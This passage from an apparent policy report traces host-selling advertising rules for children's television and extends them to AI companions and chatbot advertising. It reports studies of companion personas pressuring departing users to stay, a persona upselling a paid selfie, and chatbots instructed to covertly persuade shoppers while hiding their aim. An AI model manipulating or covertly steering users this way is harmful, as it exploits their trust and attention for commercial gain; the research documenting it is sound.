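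These surveys began four years after the ban, so the estimate comes from differences between groups rather than from changes in the same families before and after it. The estimate would be wrong if French-speaking families' taste for fast food differed for reasons that the comparison groups did not capture. An appeal court ruled against the ban in 1986, so advertisers may have taken it less seriously until the Supreme Court restored it in 1989.

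Neither study can separate the influence of characters from that of advertising in general, because Quebec banned both together. The studies make it plausible that a broad ban changes what families buy, but a legislature cannot use them to estimate how much of that effect it would get by banning only characters.

| Rule | Trigger | Scope | Exemption | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US host selling | A programme's host or character sells | During or next to that programme | None needed for mascots without a show | FCC |
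| Canada, clause 7 | A character well known to children endorses a product | All children's broadcast advertising | Advertisers' own characters, including licensed use | Ad Standards, backed by CRTC licences |
| Britain, advertising breaks | A children's programme's star appears in a commercial | During or next to that programme | Characters created for advertisements | ASA, backed by Ofcom |
| Britain, 9pm rule | A regular performer endorses a product of special interest to children | All channels before 9pm | None for mascots | ASA, backed by Ofcom |
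| Britain, food | A licensed character or celebrity appears in a commercial for unhealthy food | Television commercials targeting primary-school children or younger | Advertisers' own characters selling their own products | ASA, backed by Ofcom |
| Quebec | An advertisement is directed at children under 13 | All media, with or without a character | Some magazines, packages, shop windows and children's shows | Quebec's consumer protection office and the courts |

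## The 2004 website rule and the move online

Quebec's ban applies in every medium, but the FCC wrote its host-selling policy for television. By the early 2000s some American stations were showing website addresses during children's programmes, for example in text crawling along the bottom of the screen. A child could watch a cartoon bear on television and then visit his website, where the same bear might be selling lunchboxes. In 2004 the FCC made a rule about which addresses a station could show. This is the only time it has extended its host-selling policy to an interactive medium.

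### The 2004 order

The question came up while the FCC was deciding how its children's rules should apply to digital television. Some advocates wanted it to prohibit all direct links to commercial websites during children's programmes. The FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2004) instead adopted a milder test, similar to one proposed by Sesame Workshop. A station could show a website's address during a programme for children aged 12 and under only if the site met four conditions:

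1. It offered a substantial amount of genuine content about the programme, or other noncommercial content.
2. It was not mainly intended for selling or advertising.
3. Its home page and menus clearly labelled the commercial sections.
4. The page at the displayed address had no commercial purpose, and did not even contain a link marked "store".

If a site met all four, the station could show its address for as long as it liked, and the site's shop could sell merchandise based on the programme.

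The FCC added a stricter rule for host selling. A station could not show a site's address at all, even in the commercial breaks, if the site used the programme's characters to sell anything. The four conditions, by contrast, did not apply to addresses shown only in the breaks.

Both rules covered cable operators as well as broadcasters. Stations had to certify at licence renewal that they had complied, and keep records to prove it.

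The rule covered website addresses shown on screen but not direct links, which would have let a child go from the programme to a website without typing an address. Hardly any such links existed, and the FCC thought it "premature and unduly speculative" to regulate them. It did warn companies not to use interactive technology to get around the advertising limits.

### The 2006 revision

Children's groups and broadcasters both petitioned the FCC to reconsider parts of the order, according to TV Technology's *FCC revises children's TV obligations*. Opponents of the host-selling rule pointed out that characters often do harmless work on a website, such as decorating a page or guiding children to the next one. They also said that selling a toy bear with the character's face on it seemed to break the rule, even though the FCC had said a site's shop could sell programme merchandise. The advocates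 replied that some websites clearly engaged in host selling and that the FCC could settle doubtful cases one at a time.

Industry representatives and children's advocates then negotiated a joint proposal, which the FCC adopted in September 2006. The FCC had suspended the website rules in the meantime and lifted the suspension on 2 January 2007, when the changes took effect, so the broad 2004 version seems never to have applied to any station.

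The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (2006) kept the four conditions almost unchanged but narrowed the host-selling rule from whole websites to pages "primarily devoted to free noncommercial content" about the programme or one of its characters. A station may not show the site's address during or next to the programme if, at that time, those pages sell products featuring the character or use the character to "actively sell" products.

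The FCC also made three exemptions. The rule does not apply to another company's site linked from the programme's website, to another company's commercial that gives the address of an outside site, or to pages mainly devoted to many characters from many programmes. The broadcaster Univision asked for a definition of "third party", but the FCC thought the purpose was clear enough: companies should not have to police websites they do not control.

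Suppose the bear's website meets the four conditions and has a home page, a page of puzzles that he introduces, and a labelled shop. Suppose also that a station shows the home page's address during his programme. The two versions of the host-selling rule would treat his activities differently.

| What happens online | 2004 version | 2006 version |
|---|---|---|
| The bear explains the puzzles and sells nothing | Allowed, though some petitioners found this unclear | Allowed |
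| The shop sells toy bears, without a pitch from him | Apparently barred | Allowed |
| In the shop, the bear says "Take me home today!" | Barred | Apparently allowed |
| The puzzle page sells toy bears | Apparently barred | Barred |
| The bear interrupts a puzzle to recommend a lunchbox | Barred | Barred |
| A cereal commercial during his show gives the cereal company's web address, and he sells cereal on that site | Barred | Exempt |
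| He sells cereal on a page shared by characters from many programmes | Barred | Exempt |

The FCC presented the change as a way to let shops sell merchandise with a character's picture on it. But both prohibitions apply only to pages of mainly free content, so the rule, surprisingly, does not stop the bear from pitching the merchandise himself once a child has reached the shop.

This fits poorly with the FCC's stated reason, which was again that advertisers exploit children's trust in characters, on the air or on a website. A separate, labelled shop helps a child who might confuse a puzzle with an advertisement. It does much less for a child who trusts the bear, since the same bear is asking the child to buy. As in 1974, the FCC justified its rule partly by children's trust but set limits better suited to preventing confusion.

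An AI company could also satisfy the page-by-page approach easily. Its app could have a shop screen with Mia's face on it, where she recommends whatever her maker is paid to promote. By analogy with the 2006 rule, she would be barred from selling only in her ordinary conversations. That would still be a restriction, because a user would have to go to the shop before hearing a pitch. But the restriction would fail if Mia could tell a user, in the middle of a conversation about insomnia, that she had something to show him in the shop.

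### Why the rule stopped at the television screen

Petitioners argued in 2006 that the FCC had no authority over websites. The FCC replied that it was regulating the advertising of commercial websites on television, which was clearly within its authority, and not the content of the internet. It compared showing a shop's web address during a programme to a host telling children to race to the local toy store.

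The same narrowness helped the FCC defend the rule under the First Amendment's test for restrictions on commercial speech. The FCC said that the government had a substantial interest in protecting children from excessive advertising. It called the burden minimal because stations could still publicise their websites during their many hours of other programming and, subject to the host-selling rule, in children's commercial breaks. The FCC could not have used that argument to defend a ban on characters selling to children on any website.

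However, a station could comply by removing the address from the screen without changing the website. The rule did not protect a child who found the site through a search engine. If the bear's makers released the show only on YouTube, a streaming service or an app, no broadcaster or cable operator would be involved, so the FCC would have nobody to hold responsible.

The rule was also covering fewer programmes on television. The advertising limits apply to programmes made for children up to 12, and a station tells the FCC which ages each educational programme is for. *Reply to Comments Proposing Changes to the FCC's Children's Television Rules* (2017), by the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood and Center for Digital Democracy, cites a 2016 report in the trade publication Deadline Hollywood that every ABC, CBS, Fox and CW station had declared all its children's shows to be for ages 13 to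 16, and that NBC was due to follow. Younger children could still watch these shows, but the stations no longer had to follow the advertising limits when airing them.

### The requests for repeal

In April 2017 the FCC asked which of its media rules it should change or drop. NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, asked the agency to repeal the website rule. CBS, Disney, Fox and Univision asked for permission to put branded content in children's programmes and complained that YouTube did not have to follow the FCC's rules.

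NCTA argued that the FCC had made the rule to stop advertisers from interacting with children through their televisions, and that this still hardly ever happened. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (now Fairplay) and the Center for Digital Democracy answered that media companies were already selling "programmatic" advertising, which uses data and automation to choose which viewers see a commercial. That is a reason to worry about television advertising, but it has little to do with showing a web address on the screen. A better answer was that the rule had never depended on interactive television, because children could type in a web address they saw on the screen.

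NCTA's stronger argument, quoted in Next TV's *Cable Pitches Looser Kids' Regs at FCC*, was that if a clear label is enough to help children recognise the commercial parts of a site, there is no obvious reason to ban labelled advertising from the first page they see. NCTA also complained that the conditions "heavily regulate the look and feel" of programme makers' websites. This was a fair criticism of the FCC's claim to be leaving internet content alone, since a company that wanted its web address on television had to design its site to suit the FCC. But NCTA assumed that labels work, and Kunkel's experiment gives some reason to doubt that, because many children who correctly identified a commercial when asked had still made it part of the story.

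The FCC kept the rule. Its 2019 overhaul of children's programming requirements left the commercial limits unchanged, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Makes Significant Changes to Children's Programming Rules* (2019). Next TV's *NCTA Decries Kids TV Regulatory Disparity with OTT* reports that NCTA tried again, complaining that YouTube, Netflix and Amazon all offered children programmes without any FCC restrictions on advertising. The disparity is real, but it is as much a reason to extend the rule to those companies as to repeal it.

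The website rule faced another threat in 2025, when the FCC, now under Brendan Carr, invited suggestions for rules to delete. Broadcasters asked it to scrap nearly all their reporting and filing duties, according to Communications Daily's *Broadcasters and MVPDs Take Aim at FCC Rules in 'Delete' Filings* (2025). By March 2026 the FCC had finished the first phase of the work and removed about 1,274 provisions, according to Carr's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). The section containing the website rule survived. The FCC's *Commercial limits in children's programs* (2014) includes the host-selling paragraph and its three exemptions, worded as in the 2006 proposal, and eCFR's *Television Broadcast Stations*, the government's continually updated edition of the regulations, still listed that section on 11 August 2026. The rule is very probably still in force, though its audience has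 largely moved elsewhere.

### The industry's own rule

Online, the nearest equivalent to the host-selling policy comes from the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), which the advertising industry set up in 1974, the year of the FCC's Report. BBB National Programs, a non-profit organisation that runs several self-regulation schemes, operates CARU. CARU's guidelines cover advertising to children under 13 on any platform. In July 2021 it revised them to cover influencers and in-app advertising for the first time (BBB National Programs, *Children's Advertising Review Unit Issues Revised Guidelines for Responsible Advertising to Children*, 2021), and the changes took effect in January 2022.

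CARU borrowed the FCC's formula for characters. BBB National Programs' *Can Kids Tell What's an Ad?* cautions advertisers against using a character from a children's programme to promote a product during or next to that programme. It adds that doing so is illegal in children's shows on traditional television, so the same conduct online breaks only a guideline.

CARU is more explicit than the FCC about attachment. BBB National Programs' *For Brands and Influencers* (2021) explains that when a child has a parasocial relationship with a character or personality, an endorsement from that figure can strongly affect how much weight the child gives an advertiser's claims. So an advertiser should take more care with a popular character than with an unknown actor, even if the advertisement is clearly marked. A law-firm note on LexBlog about a CARU conference similarly said that "#Ad" beside a cartoon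 character would probably not be enough for a child.

CARU monitors children's media without waiting for complaints. It asks companies to correct problems voluntarily and can refer those that refuse to the FTC or a state attorney general, but it cannot fine anyone. According to the law firm Olshan, routine monitoring led CARU to investigate Vlad and Niki, a children's YouTube channel, over both its videos and its advertising. The advocates who opposed repeal of the website rule told the FCC in 2017 that CARU's guidelines were "neither actively enforced nor enforceable". Saying they were not actively enforced was too harsh, at least by the time of the Vlad and Niki investigation. But the guidelines are unenforceable unless a government agency takes up a referral, which depends on whether the company has also broken a law.

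### Influencers and unboxing videos

In an unboxing video, someone opens a new toy on camera and plays with it, and in many popular ones that person is a child. If the toy's maker has paid for the video, the whole video is host selling. The FCC's policy is based on programmes and advertisements being separate, so that a station can keep the host out of the advertisements. A paid unboxing video has no separate programme, so the closest television category is the program-length commercial.

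In October 2016 the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, the Center for Digital Democracy and Public Citizen asked the FTC to investigate influencer advertising aimed at children. The FTC had taken no enforcement action by August 2017. The Campaign and the Center told the FCC that they knew of no FTC action against unfair or deceptive advertising to children in the past thirty years. They had overlooked the 1997 case against the Camel cigarette cartoon, though it was twenty years old by then. They believed the 1980 law that stopped the FTC's attempt at a general ban had also made the agency unwilling to use the powers it kept.

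Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, complained to the FTC in 2019 about Ryan ToysReview, a popular YouTube channel in which a small boy played with toys. The group argued that preschool viewers could not tell which videos were sponsored. Three years later, the FTC had not announced a case against the channel.

Complaints about children's privacy had better results. In 2019 Musical.ly, the video app that became TikTok, agreed to pay $5.7 million after CARU referred it to the FTC. Later that year Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million. In both cases the companies had allegedly collected personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which a 1998 statute forbids. Afterwards YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos made for children, but an influencer could still promote a toy in the video itself. The FTC could act against the data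 collection because Congress had written a clear rule about it. To act against host selling online, the FTC would have had to prove that each practice was deceptive or unfair.

### The FTC on blurred advertising

The FTC held a public workshop on the problem in October 2022. In September 2023 its staff published a paper on "blurred" advertising, meaning advertising so mixed with entertainment that children may not recognise it. The staff's first recommendation was that companies avoid blurring altogether, separate advertising from other content, and use both pictures and speech to tell children that an advertisement is coming.

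The staff gave disclosure a smaller role. They recommended that influencers disclose a promotion aloud and in writing, when the product appears and in words a child can follow. But they doubted that disclosure could do much for younger children, who may not understand what advertising is for even when told they are watching it. The experiments on television support that doubt, since even Ballard-Campbell's explicit warning was only that a commercial was coming.

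The paper's advice is similar to the FCC's separation principle but doesn't go as far as its ban on host selling. An influencer who finished a story, announced an advertisement and then praised a toy would largely satisfy the staff's advice, but a television host who did the same would break the FCC's policy. The advice therefore does little to address children's attachment to the influencer, and the experiment on sponsored videos suggests that notices may work least well for the most attached children.

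Neither the workshop nor the paper created new obligations. The FTC revised its endorsement guides in June 2023, adding that it might question practices in advertising to children that it would accept in advertising to adults. The guides only interpret existing law, so the FTC would still have to bring and win a case to enforce that view.

### From influencers to chatbots

In 2025 CARU published guidance on generative AI and children that lists parasocial relationships with chatbots as a risk. An advertiser following CARU's older advice could check whether children already loved a character before using it in an ad. But children may become attached to a chatbot during the same conversations in which it sells to them, so a company cannot rule out this risk by checking whether the character is already famous.

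The guidance is advice to companies, and it has the same weakness as CARU's other rules. A toy maker that cares about its reputation with parents has a good reason to follow it. A company whose chatbot earns money mainly by keeping children attached has much less reason, and CARU could only ask the company to change or refer it to a government agency. CARU also covers only children under 13, so its remit includes a talking bear for six-year-olds but not a companion made for teenagers or adults.

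## How AI companions sell and keep users

By late 2026 AI companies were showing labelled advertisements beside chats, using chats to target advertisements elsewhere, and charging users for more intimate versions of a persona. When users said goodbye, many companion personas pressed them to stay. The practice closest to host selling is paid promotion inside a chatbot's replies. It was much rarer, but Amazon was doing it in its shopping assistant.

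*The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) surveyed nine large companies for the Center for Digital Democracy between April and June 2026. It classed seven as confirmed or likely to be advertising inside AI chats, using chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. The other two were TikTok, which had no separate chatbot, and Anthropic, which had promised in February to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising but said it would be open about any change to that policy.

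| Company and assistant | Advertising in the chat, June 2026 | Chats used to target advertising |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes, below replies | Yes |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes, below replies | Yes |
| Amazon, Alexa for Shopping | Yes, within replies | Yes |
| Meta, Meta AI | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini app | No, but Google's AI search has it | Unclear, likely |
| Snap, My AI | Tested | Likely |
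| xAI, Grok | Announced, unconfirmed | Likely |
| Anthropic, Claude | No | No |
| TikTok | No separate chatbot | Not applicable |

The evidence is strong for the first four companies and mostly indirect for Google, Snap and xAI. Kopp used Claude to help research and draft the survey, which is awkward because Claude's maker, Anthropic, looks best in it. However, Anthropic's promise is public and easy to check. The survey leaves out dedicated companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI.

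### Labelled advertisements

In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT, and it began doing so on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's replies.

The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers on ChatGPT rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then the ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and OpenAI had reported revenue from them at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a larger visual format, which can appear while a user waits for ChatGPT to generate a picture.

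OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that advertisers cannot see conversations. One system writes the reply and another chooses the ad. According to EconoTimes, the second system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and a language model generates candidates based on the chat. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that this model interprets several turns of conversation and that advertisers compete in an auction.

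The separation therefore works in only one direction, since the conversation helps to choose the advertisement even though the advertisement should not affect the reply. In the United States, OpenAI also uses past chats and stored memories to choose advertisements unless the user turns this off. If a man complains to ChatGPT about his old mattress, he may see a mattress advertisement directly below sympathetic advice, and buying that mattress may look like the next step even though ChatGPT has not recommended it.

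This is still much closer to an ordinary television commercial than to host selling. OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. That should cover much emotional support, though perhaps not a chat about a lonely weekend. For the duration of its test, OpenAI promised not to show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Kopp points out that OpenAI has not extended this promise beyond the test, that its age predictions are imperfect, and that no outsider has audited them.

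Microsoft has put advertisements in Copilot since 2024. They appear beneath the replies and are labeled "Sponsored", but a feature called Ad Voice also adds an explanation of why an advertisement is relevant. If users read that explanation as Copilot's own, it resembles a television presenter introducing a commercial, even if the presenter never praises the product. Microsoft reports that people click on advertisements in Copilot 73% more often than in traditional search. Trust in the assistant might explain some of the difference, but so might advertisements that better match what people want.

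### Paid content inside replies

In February 2026 Google announced labelled, sponsored product recommendations inside the conversational results of its AI search. On 25 March Amazon started charging advertisers for "Sponsored Prompts" within the replies of its shopping assistant. The assistant matches products to the shopper's question, labels them as sponsored, and writes some of the advertising copy itself from the product description and the advertiser's keywords. Goutbeek therefore overstated the case in April by writing that no major provider was placing sponsored content directly in its answers.

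The statement is more accurate for the chatbots that people are likely to confide in. OpenAI was still keeping advertisements out of ChatGPT's replies in October. In June, Kopp found no advertising inside conversations with Meta AI or in the Gemini app, though executives at Meta and Google had left open the possibility of adding it. Elon Musk announced in August 2025 that Grok would include paid placements in its replies, but Kopp could not confirm that xAI had introduced them.

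A shopper who asks Amazon's assistant for a kettle expects Amazon to sell one, so a sponsored kettle is less of a betrayal than Mia's sleep app. But the same assistant speaks through Echo devices in people's homes. Kopp reports that on Echo speakers without a screen, an older feature called "By the Way" suggests products after a conversation without saying aloud whether they are sponsored. Once an adult sets up the speaker, it answers anyone in the house, and voice purchasing is on by default. A child could therefore hear a suggestion from Alexa, which many young children believe always tells the truth, and order the product on a parent's account.

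Snap has come closest to paid promotion by a companion. It places My AI at the top of a user's chat list, above real friends, and has tested sponsored links and product recommendations in My AI's conversations. By mid-2026 it was relying more on "AI Sponsored Snaps", in which an advertiser's own AI agent appears among the user's chats. A rule modelled on the television ban on host selling would probably allow these agents, for the same reason that the ban lets a cereal company hire an actor the children don't know. Other companies could also bring in advertisers' agents if a law stopped their own personas from selling.

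Companions have barely begun to make paid recommendations, so a ban would mostly prevent companies from starting. If the ban also covered shopping assistants, Amazon would have to change an existing product, and Google might too. Most of the industry could give up the practice at little cost, as with host selling in 1974. That could change quickly, since OpenAI's advertising revenue grew from nothing to an annual rate of $1 billion in less than seven months.

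### Personas that sell their own upgrades

The clearest account of a persona making a sales pitch comes from the legal scholar Claire Boine, who tested Replika with the persona set to friendship. After sixteen messages, the persona offered her a blurred selfie that she would have had to pay to see clearly. One researcher's test of one app cannot establish how often personas do this, but in this case the friendship setting did not keep the persona from using a suggestive picture to sell a subscription.

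Sixteen messages are hardly enough to form a deep attachment, so the offer probably appealed more to curiosity than to trust. A user who has confided in the same persona for a year might find such an offer harder to refuse, but Boine did not test long-term use.

More often, the company charges for the persona, which makes no sales pitch itself. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes a companion mode that xAI offered to paying Grok subscribers. One of its characters, a sexualised cartoon woman called Ani, greeted a user as "my favorite person". The AI toys that limit free conversation to 30 hours a month similarly charge for more. Figueroa cites a married man whose wife found out that he had paid an app $10,000 for extras with his virtual girlfriend.

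OpenAI ended up charging for a personality that people already loved. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, a model many users had become attached to, with the less flattering GPT-5. After an outcry it brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying users. Users who missed GPT-4o had a reason to subscribe without the model asking them to, so a ban on sales pitches would not affect this kind of selling.

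### Appeals to stay

The best evidence on how AI companions appeal to users to stay comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues. They tested six apps by sending each persona four messages and then a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional pressure to stay.

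The companion pressured users who were leaving to stay in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental health and wellness, never did. The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The pressure appeared after only four messages, so it seems to be the apps' normal behaviour rather than something that develops over a long relationship.

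The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

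| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

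All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues' headline figure is that engagement rose by up to 14 times, partly because people say so little after an ordinary goodbye. Even the most effective message, in which Jessie had "one more thing" to say, added less than a minute and a half. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed a little longer just to be polite, and one told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

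People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed. Enjoyment did not explain the effect, so it is hard to defend these messages as something users want. Guilt did not explain it either, but most people probably feel little guilt towards a chatbot they met fifteen minutes earlier. In a third experiment, hinting that the user would miss something worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

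These results show that people will stay for a companion they don't know, but not how much longer an attached user would stay. They therefore don't test whether attachment gives a persona special power, as the argument from children's trust in television characters predicts. They do give regulators a reason to cover retention appeals to all users, without first having to prove that a particular user had become attached.

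The backlash is also unlikely to stop the practice. Participants said they would be much more likely to quit after the persona grabbed their arm or said it needed them. Hinting at something they would miss kept people longest, but made them no more likely to quit. A company could therefore drop the needy and threatening messages, keep the hints, and lose hardly any customers. However, participants were judging a single exchange on an app they had never used, and real users might tire of hearing "one more thing" every night.

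De Freitas (2026), in a later summary with the same title, adds that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they saw the message as deliberately manipulative. Persuasion knowledge therefore seems to give adults some protection, but only if they recognise the tactic as it happens.

Claypool describes companion apps that send messages such as "I miss you" to users who have not opened them for some time. These messages may matter more than appeals made when a user says goodbye, because notifications can also reach people who close the app without a farewell. De Freitas and colleagues found that only about a quarter of users on three real apps said goodbye before leaving.

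### Advertising targeted with chats

A company can profit from chats without putting advertisements in them. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people say and type to Meta AI to target advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It says it leaves out sensitive topics, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. If a user tells Meta AI that he can't sleep, that should count as health and not affect his advertisements, but saying he is thinking of buying a mattress probably will affect them.

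Kopp reports that American users cannot opt out. Meta excludes users it recognises as minors from the system, but it would treat a 15-year-old who gave a false age as an adult. Meta's notice refers to "your interactions with AIs", which seems broad enough to include its companion characters on Facebook and Instagram as well as its general assistant.

This information may be worth a lot to advertisers. Kopp cites Iqbal and colleagues (2022), who found that data from people's use of Echo speakers could raise advertisers' bids up to 30 times. Amazon denies sharing voice data with advertisers. Snap says in its help pages that it may use people's data from My AI to personalise advertisements, and My AI collects a user's location even when the user has hidden it from friends.

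A host-selling rule would not apply to any of this. A ban on selling in conversation might even make targeting more attractive to companies, since they could still earn money by using what users confide to choose ads shown outside the conversation.

### What advertising and subscriptions reward

Advertisers pay for attention and for information about what people want. The longer a user talks to an AI companion, the more advertisements the company behind it can show, and the personal details the user shares can help it choose more profitable ones. Goutbeek notes that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, which would leave a lot of time for advertising. Advertising therefore gives companies a reason to design personas that keep users talking, get them to confide, and recommend advertisers' products.

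A flat subscription gives the company a different incentive, which is to keep the user subscribed. The user pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and the company pays for the computing, so an extra hour of chat reduces its profit. Suppose the company makes $6 a month from each subscriber and 10% of them cancel every month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and brings in $60. If an affectionate plea from the persona cuts monthly cancellations to 5%, the average subscriber stays for twenty months and brings in $120, even though the service is no better.

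Subscriptions partly align a company with its users, as people often argue, because the users are the customers. A company funded by subscriptions doesn't need a sleep-app maker's money, so it has less reason to let Mia recommend the app. But a subscription does not rule out advertising, as OpenAI's Go plan shows. The argument also assumes that people keep paying only for what is good for them, and the evidence for that is weak.

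Replika sells subscriptions, yet its personas responded with emotional pressure to almost a third of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested. This could make business sense if daily users are less likely to cancel. In a randomised trial with 3,532 participants, which Goutbeek cites, those assigned to more frequent AI use reported no improvement in well-being but a stronger desire to use it. A company could sell subscriptions to such people for years without improving their well-being.

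Claypool cites a Harvard Business School case study which reports that Replika found in its own research that heavy users were often struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or losing a job. Some of them may benefit greatly from having something to talk to, but people in such difficulty are poorly placed to judge whether the companion is helping, and they will find it hard to leave.

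Goutbeek treats attachment as a danger of advertising because it keeps users from switching to a rival, but his two examples suggest that it is just as dangerous with subscriptions. One is the return of GPT-4o, six months before ChatGPT carried advertisements. The other is Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023, after which users grieved as if they had lost a partner and the company restored the feature for some of them. Both companies could truthfully say they were giving customers what they wanted, so customer demand is a poor safeguard when people have become dependent on the product.

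A companion can let people leave without pressure, as Flourish did. The comparison of only six apps is too small to show whether the reason was its business model, its focus on wellness or simply its makers' choice.

Companion apps may not be able to rely on subscriptions for long. Claypool cites a forecast by the analytics company Appfigures that the 337 revenue-earning companion apps it tracked would together bring in just over $120 million in 2025. By the following August, ChatGPT's advertisements alone were earning about eight times as much at an annual rate. A struggling companion company would have reason to try advertising too, and its users have already told its personas what they worry about.

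## Experiments on whether adults resist persuasive chatbots

To resist a paid recommendation, an adult has to notice it, remember that somebody is paying for it, and discount the advice enough to decide differently. Experiments since 2024 suggest that many adults do not notice when a chatbot is selling to them, and that a warning often fails to protect them. But nearly all the participants were talking to a chatbot that was new to them, so the results may not apply to someone who has talked to the same AI companion every evening for a year.

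### Sponsored recommendations inside replies

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 179 adults used a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. Some participants got ordinary replies, some got replies containing product recommendations, and some got the same kind of recommendations with a small "Sponsored" link. For example, the chatbot might suggest a particular calorie-tracking app to someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan, according to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026).

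At least two-thirds of the people in each advertising group noticed products or brands, but many did not think of them as advertising. One participant saw the names of two online course providers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular. About half of the 58 people shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only four clicked on it. People using the better of the two models rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without any, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Many participants called the advertising manipulative once they learned about it.

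Each group had only about 30 people, so the differences in ratings could be due to chance. The finding that people missed the advertisements is harder to dismiss, because the chatbot advertised whenever the product was even slightly relevant. One paid recommendation in a month of ordinary conversation would be much easier to miss.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured people's choices by asking 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot, which either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or was instructed to persuade people to choose them. In one version of the persuasive chatbot, the researchers labelled the sponsored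 books and warned people that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
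| Chatbot persuades and hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that actually were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. A person choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade.

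Much of the chatbot's influence seems to have come from giving the unsponsored books short, flat descriptions or adding caveats about them. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did this more. Labeling the sponsored book does not address how the chatbot describes the others.

The label and warning reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Even if the true reduction were 12 points, about half the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book.

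Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction. Another explanation is that most people did not care much which book they got, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar. Steering such people from one novel to another is much easier than getting them to spend their own money, which the experiment did not test.

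### What a label has to reveal

Labels work better when they give people information they lack. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, which is practically no difference. Nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI.

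A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot's effect on this group fell to 6.3 points. They silently argued back more and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, as researchers on persuasion knowledge would expect.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites a sales experiment by Luo and colleagues in which disclosing that the seller was an AI cut purchases by more than 79%. This result may differ from the others because the customers had probably assumed they were dealing with a person. Mia's users know that she is an AI, so reminding them would probably not reduce her sales much.

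A disclosure like the successful one would say that the sleep app's maker pays for Mia's recommendation and that her instructions are to get the user to subscribe. This is much more informative than the word "Sponsored". But even the full disclosure left half the effect in place, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that it may weaken as people get used to it. Such a disclosure also depends on the company describing its instructions truthfully.

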